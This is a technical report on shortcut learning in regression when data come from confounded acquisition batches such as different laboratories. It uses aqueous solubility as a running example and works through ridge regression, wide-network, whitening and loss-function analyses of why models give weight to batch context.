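# Shortcut learning in regression with batch-dependent confounders

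## What batches, context and shortcuts are

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model bases its predictions on something that happened to correlate with the right answer in the training data, and makes errors when that correlation no longer holds. In regression, where the answer is a number such as a temperature, an age or a concentration, these correlations often come from how people collect data. Large data sets usually combine data from several laboratories, hospitals or cameras. Each source tends to leave traces in the inputs and to cover its own part of the target's range, so a model can lower its training error by recognising which source an example came from.

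Chemists report solubility in water as log S, the base-10 logarithm of a compound's highest concentration in solution, in moles per litre. *AqSolDB, a curated reference set of aqueous solubility and 2D descriptors* (Sorkun, Khetan and Er, 2019) classes compounds with log S between 0 and −2 as soluble and those below −4 as insoluble. Suppose laboratory A works mostly on soluble drug candidates, with an average log S of −1, and laboratory B on greasy compounds, with an average of −5. Within each laboratory, the values have a standard deviation of one log unit. A modeller pools the two collections and trains a model to predict log S from molecular structure.

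The model's inputs don't include the laboratory's name, but the molecules' structures reveal it. Chemists in one group reuse the same scaffolds, functional groups and reactions, a pattern that Blevins and Quigley (2025) call "chemist style" in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*. They found that structure alone often narrows down who made a molecule to a handful of chemists. A rule that only identified the laboratory and predicted −1 or −5 accordingly would typically be off by about one log unit, without using any chemistry of dissolution.

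Such a division of labour between laboratories is realistic. *Will we ever be able to accurately predict solubility?* (Llompart, Minoletti and colleagues, 2024) describes the OECD's test guideline, which recommends shaking the compound in a flask when its solubility is above 10 mg/L, and column elution or slow stirring below that. For a molecule of 300 grams per mole, this threshold is a log S of about −4.5. A laboratory that specialises in one method will therefore tend to measure compounds on one side of the threshold.

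### Regression, error and environments

Regression means fitting a function that turns an input $x$ into a prediction $s(x)$ of a number $y$, the target. The squared error of a prediction is $(s(x)-y)^2$. Ordinary training, which goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the $n$ training examples from all sources and looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the smallest average squared error:

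$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(s_\theta(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2 .$$

The formula contains no term for the origin of an example, and none for how the model arrives at its number.

In-distribution error is the average squared error on fresh examples from the same distribution as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) error here means the average squared error on data where the link between context and target differs from training. With equal numbers of compounds from A and B, the laboratory-recognising rule has an in-distribution mean squared error of 1, which is the variance inside each laboratory. A constant guess of −3 would have an error of 5, so the rule appears to predict well. If A and B swap projects but keep their house styles, the rule's predictions are off by about four log units, and its mean squared error rises to $4^2+1=17$.

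An environment is a set of data that shares one distribution, and the output of one laboratory is a typical case. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Peeling Context from Cause for Molecular Property Prediction*, write a prediction in environment $e$ as a sum of two parts:

$$s(x,e) = a\,c(x) + b\,q(x,e).$$

The intrinsic signal $c(x)$ is the part of the input whose relation to the target stays the same in every environment, for example the contribution of a charged group to solubility. The batch context $q(x,e)$ consists of features whose relation to the target depends on the environment. Training sets the weights $a$ on the signal and $b$ on the context, which stay fixed after training. The laboratory-recognising rule has $a=0$ and $b=1$, with $q$ equal to −1 or −5. A model with $b=0$ ignores the context.

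The $e$ inside $q$ can mean that the value of $q$ changes between environments, as when a camera alters the pixels of a photograph. It can also mean that $q$ stays the same but the amount of information it gives about $y$ changes, as with a molecule, whose structure is the same whoever measures it. The additive form is a simplification, because in a neural network the context can modify the effect of the intrinsic signal, and then no single number $b$ describes the network's reliance on context.

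Context can be present without doing harm. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) gives the example of a patient's eyesight and the light in the room. The light becomes a problem for ERM only if it is statistically associated with eyesight, for instance because people more often leave it on for patients who see badly. Least-squares training will then usually give the context some weight, because doing so lowers the training error.

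### Two meanings of "batch"

In the laboratory sciences, a batch, or more precisely an acquisition batch, is a group of examples measured together, such as those from one plate, one scanner or one hospital's intake. Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *When no answer is better than a wrong answer*, quote a consensus definition of a batch effect as the systematic technical differences between such groups, "unrelated to any biological variation". In machine learning, a batch is instead a mini-batch, the small set of examples from which the training algorithm computes one update of the model. Software usually draws it at random from the pooled data.

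Acquisition batches are easy to confuse with the mini-batches used in training, as the paper by Li and colleagues shows. They motivate their method with spurious correlations that come from data sets and batches, and so from how the data were acquired. In their equations, however, $e$ indexes randomly shuffled mini-batches.

This matters because random mini-batches all come from one distribution. In the solubility example, the correlation between "looks like laboratory A" and log S is about 0.89 in the pooled data, and sampling noise typically shifts it by no more than a few hundredths in random mini-batches of 64 compounds. Inside laboratory A alone the correlation does not exist, because every compound comes from A. After the project swap it is −0.89. A feature's correlation with the target can therefore stay steady through thousands of mini-batches and reverse in the next set of laboratory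 data. The two kinds of batch coincide only when an engineer deliberately fills each mini-batch from a single source.

A batch effect is a technical disturbance of the measurement, whereas a shortcut needs only an association between source and target, which can be large even when the disturbance is small. *SC3* (Ramani, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared independent measurements of the same compound in the same solvent. After sources of low reliability were excluded, the average disagreement was 0.106 log S, and one compound-solvent pair in twenty had a disagreement above 0.385. Older literature often cites 0.6 to 0.8. All of these figures are much smaller than the gap of four log units between laboratories A and B. Nearly all of that gap reflects which compounds the laboratories chose to study, so perfect instruments would leave it almost unchanged.

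### Three routes from context to target

Causal diagrams show how such an association arises. In each one below, an arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

$$q \leftarrow u \rightarrow y \qquad \text{(common cause)}$$

Here some variable $u$ influences both the context and the target. In the solubility case, $u$ could be the research programme, because a team that wants an injectable drug favours certain building blocks and also needs soluble products. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a model predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review receives. If book reviewers are more upbeat than clothing reviewers, and book reviews also get more helpful votes, then cheerful wording correlates with helpful votes although neither causes the other. Bridgeford and colleagues describe a medical version in which one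 acquisition batch contains mostly younger people and another mostly older people, and age also influences the disease under study.

The variable $u$ is a confounder in the proper sense, a common cause. Many machine-learning papers instead use "confounder" for the shortcut feature $q$. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) advise against this in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. The usage can lead to mistakes because the remedy for a common cause (measure it and adjust for it) differs from the remedy for an unwanted input feature.

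$$q \rightarrow k \leftarrow y \qquad \text{(selective sampling; only } k=1 \text{ enters the data)}$$

In this diagram, context and target may be unrelated in the world, but both influence $k$, which marks whether an example gets into the data set. This filter creates an association between them in the data. Veitch and colleagues imagine a collection of film reviews that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, genre predicts the score within the collection. Referral for biopsy is a common form of such filtering in medicine. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that doctors refer a skin lesion for biopsy only when it looks suspicious. Images with a biopsy result therefore do not represent skin lesions in general.

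Llompart and colleagues advise leaving compounds with solubility below the instrument's detection limit out of regression models, because their exact solubility is unknown. The advice is sound, but following it removes more of the least soluble compounds from laboratories with less sensitive instruments. Whatever identifies such a laboratory in the data is then associated with high solubility, even if the laboratory started with the same range of compounds as the others.

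$$q \leftarrow e \rightarrow y \qquad \text{(targets nested within sources)}$$

The source $e$ now determines both the traces in the input and the part of the target's range that appears in the data. Formally this is the common-cause diagram with the source in the role of $u$. It deserves separate treatment because of the gaps it leaves. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut to Nowhere*, study tasks of this kind, among them predicting air temperature from the pictures of 47 outdoor webcams and a poverty index from satellite images of 20 countries. A webcam in a cold place may never record a hot day. Xu and colleagues express the resulting problem as

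$$p_{\text{train}}(y \mid \text{source}) \neq p_{\text{test}}(y \mid \text{source}),$$

and they allow for combinations of source and target value with no training data at all. For those combinations a model has to interpolate or extrapolate, from nearby target values or from other sources. In the extreme case, perfect confounding, context and intrinsic signal never vary separately anywhere in the training data.

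In real data sets, these routes occur together. Laboratory A's compounds may be soluble because of its research programme, because its flask method suits soluble compounds, and because its instrument did not detect the less soluble ones.

### Shortcuts and ordinary distribution shift

A model that does worse on a new laboratory's data has not necessarily learned a shortcut. If the new laboratory's instrument adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 log units, the mean squared error of every model rises by 0.25. Blurred images, or molecules unlike any in the training set, can also raise a model's error whether or not it uses a shortcut. These are examples of ordinary distribution shift. By contrast, swapping the projects between A and B adds 16 to the error of the laboratory-recognising rule and nothing to the error of a model whose accuracy depends only on $c(x)$ and is the same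 for all compounds.

Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) draw this line formally for synthetic speech detection in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*. They separate the intrinsic traces of speech synthesis from features of a particular production pipeline, such as the length of silences, and from outside influences, such as telephone compression. By their definition, a model has a shortcut when a pipeline feature is associated with the label in the training data through the make-up of the data set rather than through cause and effect, and the model's internal representation still depends on that feature when the intrinsic traces are held fixed. In the additive notation, $q$ is associated with $y$ in training and $b$ is not zero. They treat the later collapse in performance as a symptom of the shortcut, not as part of its definition. That seems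 right, since a model with a large $b$ has the same defect before and after the laboratories swap projects.

The two kinds of failure often occur together. Castro and colleagues describe a model trained on sharp, high-field brain scans of mostly older patients and then used on images from ordinary scanners, with a different mix of ages. The poorer images would make prediction harder for any model. The change in ages also alters how brains look and which tumours are common, so it can break a link that only some models rely on. A single overall error figure for the new hospital would not show how much of the error came from each.

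### Context can carry real information

A feature counts as context, as defined above, because of how its relation to the target behaves from batch to batch. Whether that relation is also spurious depends on the task, and Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to judge this for each use. Steinmann and colleagues make the same point with photographs of birds. The water in the background is irrelevant to someone classifying the birds by anatomy but relevant to someone classifying them by habitat.

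Context can also be real evidence about the target. If laboratory A continues the same project next year, a molecule's resemblance to A's work is a good reason to expect it to be soluble, and a model that ignored this would predict worse. In *Clever Materials*, Jablonka (2026) studies models that may infer a material's properties from signs of who published it, and accepts that such models have legitimate value if they are used only for in-distribution prediction. Sometimes context even has a causal effect on the target. In the reviewing example, an enthusiastic customer may write a longer and more detailed review, which is more helpful. Removing every trace of enthusiasm would then remove some of what makes reviews useful.

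Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish links that exist in the world from links created by sampling. Waterbirds do live near water, but a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is linked to the birds only because of how the pictures were collected. This distinction gives some guidance on which links will last, but no guarantee, because a link that comes from a research programme also exists in the world and can end suddenly when the programme does.

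Methods that try to separate the stable part of a prediction from the rest fall into three families. The first uses the recorded batch label to estimate each acquisition batch's effect and subtract it, as the ComBat procedure does in genomics and brain imaging. The second splits or constrains the model's internal representation so that one part carries as little information about the context as possible. The third splits the output into two numbers that add up to the prediction. In the model of Li and colleagues, for example, a "causal" branch is meant to predict $c(x)$, and a context branch learns to predict the remainder.

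## Why least-squares training gives weight to batch context

Least-squares training gives weight to any feature that lowers the average squared error below the best the model can achieve with the other features alone. Batch context therefore gets weight whenever it adds information about the target that the rest of the input lacks, and real inputs nearly always lack some. Penalties on large weights, short training and very wide networks can give context weight even when the rest of the input lacks none.

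### An example with two features

This calculation is illustrative, not a published result. Let the target be the intrinsic signal $c$, with mean zero and variance 1. The model's input contains a noisy version of $c$, $z = c + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance 0.5, much as a set of molecular descriptors captures only part of what determines solubility. The input also contains a context feature $q$, which has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with $c$ in the training data. The noise is independent of both $c$ and $q$.

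The model predicts $s = az + bq$. At the smallest possible squared error, the prediction errors have zero covariance with each feature, which gives two equations:

$$1.5\,a + 0.8\,b = 1, \qquad 0.8\,a + b = 0.8 .$$

Their solution is $a \approx 0.419$ and $b \approx 0.465$. The context gets the larger weight, although the target is $c$, which $q$ does not influence. This happens because $q$ is a second imperfect reading of $c$, and using both readings gives a lower training error than using one. A model without $q$ would use $a \approx 0.667$. The mean squared errors of the two models follow, on a scale where always predicting the mean gives 1.

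| Correlation of $q$ with $c$ in the test data | Model with $q$ | Model without $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, as in training | 0.209 | 0.333 |
| 0 | 0.642 | 0.333 |
| −0.8 | 1.07 | 0.333 |

For a test correlation $r$, the error of the model with $q$ is about $0.642 - 0.541\,r$. It beats the model without $q$ only when $r$ is above 0.57, so a modest weakening of the correlation cancels the benefit. If the correlation reverses fully, the model with $q$ does worse than predicting the mean.

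For noise of variance $v$ and a training correlation $\rho$, the weights are

$$a=\frac{1-\rho^2}{1+v-\rho^2},\qquad b=\frac{\rho\, v}{1+v-\rho^2}.$$

With $v=0$, the weight on $q$ is exactly zero for every $\rho$ between −1 and 1. The weight on $q$ comes from noise in the input. Independent measurement error in the target adds the same amount to every model's error and, given plenty of data, leaves $a$ and $b$ unchanged. Measuring solubility more carefully therefore doesn't weaken this shortcut, but using descriptors that capture more of the chemistry does.

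### Ridge penalties and an exact signal

The noise enters the two equations only as the extra 0.5 in the coefficient 1.5. A ridge penalty, which adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the training error, would add $\lambda$ to that same coefficient and to the coefficient of $b$. Noise in $z$ therefore acts like a penalty on the weight of the intrinsic signal alone. This suggests that a real penalty could create reliance on context even where the input contains $c$ exactly. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved that it does in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*.

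They split the input into $d$ intrinsic features and $d$ context features, which are correlated and jointly Gaussian. The target $y$ is a weighted sum of the intrinsic features plus random label noise, so the context adds no information for anyone who knows the intrinsic features. To measure how far a trained model $s$ relies on context, they pair the context $q$ of one example with the intrinsic features $\tilde c$ of an unrelated one, and compute

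$$\mathcal{C} = \operatorname{Cov}\bigl(s(\tilde c, q),\, y\bigr),$$

where $y$ is the target of the example that supplied the context. Their illustration is a photograph of a boat on blue water, in which a truck replaces the boat. If the output still leans towards "boat", only the background can be responsible. In the two-feature example, $\mathcal{C}$ is $0.8\,b$, or 0.37.

This covariance also limits how well the model can do on data where context and intrinsic features are independent. If outputs and targets have mean zero and variance 1, the OOD error satisfies

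$$\text{OOD error} \;\ge\; 2 - 2\sqrt{1-\mathcal{C}^2}.$$

The truck's target and the boat's target are independent. If an output that should match the truck's target has correlation $\mathcal{C}$ with the boat's, its correlation with the truck's is at most $\sqrt{1-\mathcal{C}^2}$. The error is at least 0.4 when $\mathcal{C}$ is 0.6, and at least 0.8 when $\mathcal{C}$ is 0.8.

Without a penalty, and with enough examples for a unique solution, the fitted weights are

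$$\hat\theta = \theta^* + (Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top \varepsilon ,$$

where $Z$ is the table of training inputs, $\varepsilon$ the label noise and $\theta^*$ the true weights, which are zero for every context feature. The label noise has mean zero, so the expected value of $\mathcal{C}$ is exactly zero. In a single data set $\mathcal{C}$ will differ from zero by chance, but Bombari and Mondelli show that it is small when there are many features and far more examples than features. This is the case $v=0$ again, with many features in place of two.

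With a ridge penalty, and a number of examples $n$ that grows in proportion to $d$, the measure settles close to a fixed value:

$$\mathcal{C}(\lambda)\approx \theta^{*\top}\Sigma\,(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}P_q\,\Sigma\,\theta^* .$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of all the features, and $P_q$ keeps the context entries of a vector and sets the others to zero. The part $P_q\Sigma\theta^*$ lists the covariance of each context feature with the target. The part $\theta^{*\top}\Sigma(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}$ lists the weights that ridge regression would find with unlimited data and a penalty of $\tau$. The formula thus multiplies each context feature's weight by its covariance with the target and adds up the results. The effective penalty $\tau$ is the positive solution of

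$$1-\frac{\lambda}{\tau}=\frac1n\operatorname{tr}\bigl((\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\Sigma\bigr),$$

and it exceeds $\lambda$ because the sample is finite. With twice as many examples as features, $\tau$ is at most $2\lambda$.

In the two-feature example, now with no noise, the weight on $q$ is 0 without a penalty, rises to 0.14 at $\tau=0.1$, peaks at 0.25 at $\tau=0.6$, and falls to 0.07 by $\tau=10$. It rises at first because the penalty grows with the square of each weight, so two moderate weights on correlated features incur a smaller penalty than one large weight. It eventually falls because a heavy penalty shrinks the whole output towards zero.

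### What makes a context feature attractive

Bombari and Mondelli also derive upper limits on $\mathcal{C}$. Leaving aside factors that depend only on the target and the intrinsic features, one of these limits is proportional to

$$\tau\;\frac{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_{qq})-\lambda_{\min}(S)}{\lambda_{\min}(S)},\qquad S=\Sigma_{qq}-\Sigma_{qc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\Sigma_{cq}.$$

The matrix $S$ is the Schur complement, which for Gaussian data is the conditional covariance of $q$ given $c$. With one feature of each kind, $S = 1-\rho^2$, or 0.36 in the example. When the smallest eigenvalue of $S$ is close to zero, some combination of the context features nearly duplicates the intrinsic signal, and the limit on reliance becomes very loose.

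The other quantity, $\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_{qq})$, is the variance of the context along its most variable direction, and Bombari and Mondelli treat it as a measure of simplicity. A blue background is simple in this sense because its pixels vary together, and a scanner effect that brightens every pixel of an image would be similarly simple. Variance matters because a feature on a larger scale needs a smaller weight to have the same effect, and a smaller weight incurs a smaller penalty. Without a penalty, the scale would make no difference. In the noise-free example with a penalty of 0.1, multiplying $q$ by three raises its effective weight (the weight times the scale) from 0.14 to 0.17, and dividing $q$ by three lowers it to 0.055.

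This was tested on 10,000 photographs of boats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. Before training, the backgrounds were partly whitened to make their variance more even across directions. When a few directions dominated the background more strongly, $\mathcal{C}$ was larger and the ordinary test error was lower.

Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under their assumptions and with many more examples than features, the penalty $\lambda$ with the lowest in-distribution test error is greater than zero and lies in a range where $\mathcal{C}$ is positive and still rising with $\lambda$. An engineer who tunes the penalty on a random sample of the pooled data will therefore choose a value at which the model relies on context and a slightly stronger penalty would increase that reliance. The proof requires Gaussian data, a linear target and intrinsic features that are uncorrelated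 with each other and have equal variance. In an experiment on Color-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour correlates with their label, the curves of test error and $\mathcal{C}$ against $\lambda$ had the same general shape as in the theory, although the data were not Gaussian.

### Simplicity bias

Many explanations of shortcut learning start from simplicity bias, the tendency of trained models to rely on features that are easy to learn even if harder ones predict better. Researchers disagree about what makes a feature easy, and some say it is linearity. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies an exclusive-or signal, in which no single input is informative, alongside a spurious feature that is linearly related to the label. It proves that an amount of data large enough to learn the signal alone is no longer enough once the linear shortcut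 is present. It also cites an earlier analysis, with squared error, in which networks learn spurious features early in training.

The definition by variance is easier to apply to regression. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, work with linear classifiers, but their argument about the penalty applies to any linear model. Rotate the inputs to their principal directions, rescale each one to variance 1, and write $u_j$ for the weight on direction $j$ and $\lambda_j$ for its original variance. The ridge penalty then becomes

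$$\lambda\sum_j \frac{u_j^2}{\lambda_j},$$

so a direction with a hundredth of the variance costs a hundred times as much to use. If the modeller whitens the data before training, all the $\lambda_j$ are 1 and the preference disappears.

Whitening does not remove all reliance on context, however. Holstege and colleagues analyse data in which the intrinsic feature and the context feature both carry noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and they compute the weights that a classifier approaches after whitening. In standard units, these are

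$$a=\frac{(1+\sigma^2)-\rho^2}{(1+\sigma^2)^2-\rho^2},\qquad b=\frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{(1+\sigma^2)^2-\rho^2}.$$

Solving the least-squares equations for the same two features gives exactly the same weights. In the simulation, $\sigma^2$ is 0.01 and $\rho$ is 0.8, so $a$ is 0.97 and $b$ is only 0.02, and whitening appears to remove nearly all reliance on the context. With $\sigma^2=0.5$, the weights would be 0.53 and 0.25, because whitening removes only the reliance that comes from the context's scale, not the reliance that comes from noise in the signal.

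Low-variance features carry a risk of their own. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, examined linear probes, which are regressions from the internal activations of a neural network to some quantity of interest. Along each principal direction, the regression weight is

$$w=\frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance}+\lambda/n}.$$

In a sample of $n$ examples, even an irrelevant direction has a small covariance with the target by chance. Least squares divides this covariance by the direction's variance, so when $\lambda=0$, a tiny variance can produce a huge weight. A penalty prevents this by keeping the denominator above $\lambda/n$.

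In one experiment, researchers fitted probes to predict the birth years of 8,000 people from the activations of the language model Llama-2-7B. To test whether the model uses a probe's direction, they swapped in another person's value along it and checked whether the predicted decade moved towards that person's. The unpenalised probe had the lowest error on the years (0.07, against 0.25 for a ridge probe), but swapping along its direction left the error against the other person's decade at 13.7, the same as with no swap. The best ridge probe cut that error to 7.1, and stronger penalties raised it again.

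That study calls a direction "spurious" if the network does not use it, a definition that does not involve acquisition batches. The algebra still applies to batch context, and it qualifies Bombari and Mondelli's result, which assumes that no direction in the data has near-zero variance. A penalty suppresses faint traces of a batch, such as a slight mark in one corner of an image, more than conspicuous ones, such as overall brightness.

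### Wide networks behave as if penalised

Most people no longer train models by unpenalised linear regression. Networks are now usually over-parameterised, with more weights than training examples, and Bombari and Mondelli found that two-layer networks trained on Color-MNIST and CIFAR-10 relied on the context even with almost no penalty. To explain this, they analysed a random-features model. It multiplies the input by a fixed random matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the $p$ results, and fits a linear regression on them, which is the only part that training changes.

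Each nonlinear function has a linear part, of strength $\mu_1$, and a remainder of strength $\tilde\mu$. In a wide model, the linear parts together reproduce an ordinary linear regression on the input. The remainders are nearly unrelated from one training example to the next, so they act like a private noise term for each example. In the equations for the fit, they add a constant along the diagonal of a matrix, which is also where a ridge penalty appears. For $p$ much larger than $n$, the model's predictions approach those of linear ridge regression with the penalty

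$$\tilde\lambda=\frac{2d}{n}\,\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2}+\frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\,p}\,\lambda .$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ removes only the second term. The result also holds for test inputs from a shifted distribution, so the wide model treats the context the same way ridge regression does.

The size of the effect depends on the nonlinearity. With 400 features of each kind and 2,000 examples, the common tanh function gave an effective penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on context. A nearly linear function gave a penalty of about 0.005 and almost no reliance on context. The theorem assumes a random, fixed first layer, so it does not cover networks that learn their own features. For those networks, the evidence is that the curves are similar.

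### When a stronger penalty helps

*Causal Regularization (Janzing, 2019)* reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion: penalties should often be stronger than prediction alone requires, even with unlimited data. Janzing considers inputs $X$ that influence the target through weights $\alpha$, while many hidden sources $Z$ influence both:

$$X = ZM,\qquad Y = X\alpha + Z\kappa .$$

Here $M$ and $\kappa$ are random. Ordinary regression on unlimited data finds $\alpha$ plus an error term, because $X$ is correlated with the hidden contribution $Z\kappa$. A small sample without confounding also produces an error term, because $X$ is correlated with the label noise by chance. Janzing shows that the two error terms have the same distribution under matching assumptions about the random quantities. Ridge regression and the lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, shrink both.

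Cross-validation, the usual way of choosing the penalty, fails here. It fits the model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, but all parts share the same confounding, so a confounded model passes. Janzing instead estimates the strength of the confounding from the regression weights, which concentrate on low-variance directions when the confounding is random. The procedure then increases the penalty until the weights have the length that this estimate implies.

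In simulations with 30 inputs and 1,000 examples, Janzing counted a run as a success when the error in the weights was clearly lower than that of both ordinary regression and a model with all weights at zero. His ridge procedure succeeded in 69% of runs and did clearly worse than at least one of those baselines in 8%. Ridge regression with cross-validation succeeded in 8% and did clearly worse in 56%. In a physical test, a webcam fed a tiny image to a laptop screen, a light sensor measured the screen, and a random voltage drove lamps that disturbed both camera and sensor. The procedure clearly improved three of the nine cases that left room for improvement and made none worse. Janzing asks readers not to quote the claim without stating its strong assumptions.

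In *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022) worked out when recovering the causal weights takes a stronger penalty than prediction does. They measure confounding by the share of the fitted signal that it accounts for. If the causal weights and the confounding are unrelated, as Janzing's model implies, this share lies between 0 and 1, and recovering the causal weights always takes the stronger penalty. If the confounding works against the causal effect, the share can be negative, and the best penalty is then weaker than for prediction and sometimes below zero. At a share of 1 or more, the best penalty is infinite, which means that using the data makes the estimate of the causal weights worse.

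The disagreement with Bombari and Mondelli comes from different assumptions about what the input contains. In their model, the input includes everything that determines the target apart from label noise, so ordinary regression is right on average and a penalty can only bias it. In Janzing's model, something outside the input also affects the target, so ordinary regression is biased even without a penalty, and its error lies mostly in the low-variance directions that a penalty shrinks most.

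The two-feature example can show both effects. With no noise in the signal, a penalty of 0.5 raises the weight on $q$ from 0 to 0.25. With noise of variance 0.5, the same penalty lowers the weight from 0.465 to 0.339. In this noisy case, the penalty raises the in-distribution error from 0.209 to 0.241. When the correlation vanishes, the penalty lowers the error from 0.642 to 0.585, partly because the predictions lie closer to the mean. The model that ignores $q$ still does far better there, with an error of 0.333.

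Acquisition batches fit neither model well. Bombari and Mondelli's zero result may not apply directly, because real inputs rarely contain the intrinsic signal exactly. Janzing's model needs many hidden sources that act in random directions, and the version of Vankadara and colleagues needs at least as many sources as inputs. Five laboratories are only a few sources, and each may have a large effect along high-variance directions, where a ridge penalty shrinks coefficients least. A stronger penalty therefore does not reliably reduce the weight on batch context, and a modeller cannot tell from pooled data alone whether it is helping.

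### Confounding strength and training length

The formulas above all describe a fully fitted model. Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026), in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, ran a simulation that also varies the length of training. They study software that generates sound for video, and ask whether a model predicts the sound from the event on screen or from the appearance of the objects. In this report's terms, the event is the intrinsic signal and the appearance is the context.

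The simulation has eight events and eight appearances. A vector of 32 numbers encodes both, with the event at 0.6 times the strength of the appearance, plus a little noise. The target is a vector of 16 numbers that depends on the event and the distance to the source, but not on the appearance. In training, the appearance matches the event with probability $\rho$ and is otherwise random. A small neural network learns the target by minimising squared error. The table gives its mean squared error on test data in which appearance and event are independent.

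| Length of training | $\rho=0.80$ | $\rho=0.90$ | $\rho=0.95$ | $\rho=0.99$ | $\rho=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 steps | 0.0033 | 0.0049 | 0.0099 | 0.0519 | 0.1046 |
| 1,500 steps | 0.0018 | 0.0021 | 0.0028 | 0.0216 | 0.1131 |
| 6,000 steps | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | 0.1320 |

More training removes the shortcut when confounding is imperfect. At $\rho=0.99$, a random mini-batch of 256 examples contains only about two in which appearance and event disagree, but these were enough to cut the error by a factor of 35 after 6,000 steps. At $\rho=1$, the error instead rose by about a quarter with more training. That rise is modest, and a separate run of the simulation gave an error of 0.18 after 3,000 steps, so the exact trend is less certain than the finding that longer training did not help.

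This pattern fits the results on ridge regression. Gradient descent learns high-variance directions first, so stopping early has much the same effect as a ridge penalty, and training for longer is like lowering that penalty. If the signal is nearly exact and the confounding is not perfect, the weight on context falls towards zero as training continues.

At perfect confounding there is no such solution to approach. Xu, Zeng and Paisley prove this for squared error. Suppose that in training the context is a one-to-one function of the event, $q=\pi(c)$, and let $\mu(c)$ be the expected target (their version also includes the distance). The predictor $\mu(c)$ and the shortcut $\mu(\pi^{-1}(q))$ then give identical outputs on all training data and have the same training error, the lowest possible. On test data with independent context, the shortcut's additional error is

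$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|\mu(c')-\mu(c)\bigr\|^2,$$

where $c'$ is the event that the context wrongly implies. For a target that is a single number, this equals twice the variance that the signal explains, which is twice the additional error from predicting the mean. The training error does not identify the right predictor, and this is a special case of a more general limit on what pooled data can reveal.

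In these experiments, ease of learning determined which of the solutions with equal training error the network learned. When the researchers strengthened the event's part of the input from 0.2 to 4 times the strength of the appearance, with $\rho$ still at 1, the test error fell smoothly from 0.263 to 0.0027, while the in-distribution error stayed at 0.001. Enlarging the network from 2,700 to 1.1 million parameters did not help, as the test error went from 0.173 to 0.184.

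Confounding can also be perfect for only part of the data. When four of the eight events each had a fixed appearance of their own and the other four varied freely in appearance, the network's test error was 0.049 on the confounded events and 0.0012 on the rest. The equivalent in regression is a range of target values that only one laboratory measured.

Context can be harmful well before confounding is almost perfect. The weight on context jumps late in this simulation because the signal is nearly free of noise. The linear formula with $v=0.01$ shows the same late jump, with a weight of 0.09 at a correlation of 0.95, 0.33 at 0.99 and 1 at perfect correlation. With $v=0.5$, the weight is already 0.465 at a correlation of 0.8, and more training would not lower it, because it is the least-squares solution for the training distribution.

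### Explanations that depend on cross-entropy

Most theory on shortcut learning concerns classification, where models usually minimise cross-entropy instead of squared error. For labels $y=\pm1$ and an output $s$, this loss is $\log(1+e^{-ys})$. The product $ys$ is the margin, which is positive when the classification is correct. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

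In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show that this shape can lead a model to rely on a shortcut even when the input contains a perfect signal. Their data has 300 input features. One equals the label, another is a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time and is ten times as large, and the other 298 are noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples until its loss was around $10^{-9}$, then tested it on data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Its accuracy was below 40%, worse than random guessing.

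When some linear rule separates the classes, gradient descent on cross-entropy moves towards the rule that gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest weights. Reaching that margin takes a weight of 1 on the perfect signal, but only 0.1 on the shortcut. The shortcut misclassifies about a hundred examples, which the model can fit using the noise inputs. Puli and colleagues prove that, for a large enough shortcut and a small enough group of exceptions, combining the shortcut with the noise inputs needs smaller weights than any rule that depends mainly on the perfect signal. The proof covers losses with an exponentially shrinking tail, such as cross-entropy.

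Squared error has no such tail. For labels of $\pm1$ it equals $(1-ys)^2$, which is smallest at a margin of exactly 1 and rises beyond it. Puli and colleagues recommend losses of this general shape as a remedy. They prove that, with fewer inputs than examples, any linear rule that gives all the examples the same margin must put all its weight on the perfect signal. Least squares, run to completion on their data, would therefore give the shortcut a weight of exactly zero, which agrees with the two-feature formula at $v=0$.

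In a related account, gradient starvation, most examples have a tiny loss once a model has learned one feature, so they produce almost no gradient for learning another. This account also changes for linear least squares, where the gradient for a feature is proportional to its covariance with the remaining errors. The gradient therefore disappears only when the feature can no longer reduce the error. Learning a low-variance feature can be slow, but it does not stall permanently.

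The two losses differ less when there are more inputs than examples. Many sets of weights then fit the training targets exactly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. Like the maximum-margin rule, this favours inputs on a large scale. If the context is an exact copy of the signal at three times its size, 90% of the prediction comes from the context and 10% from the signal.

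## How reliance on context shows up in test data

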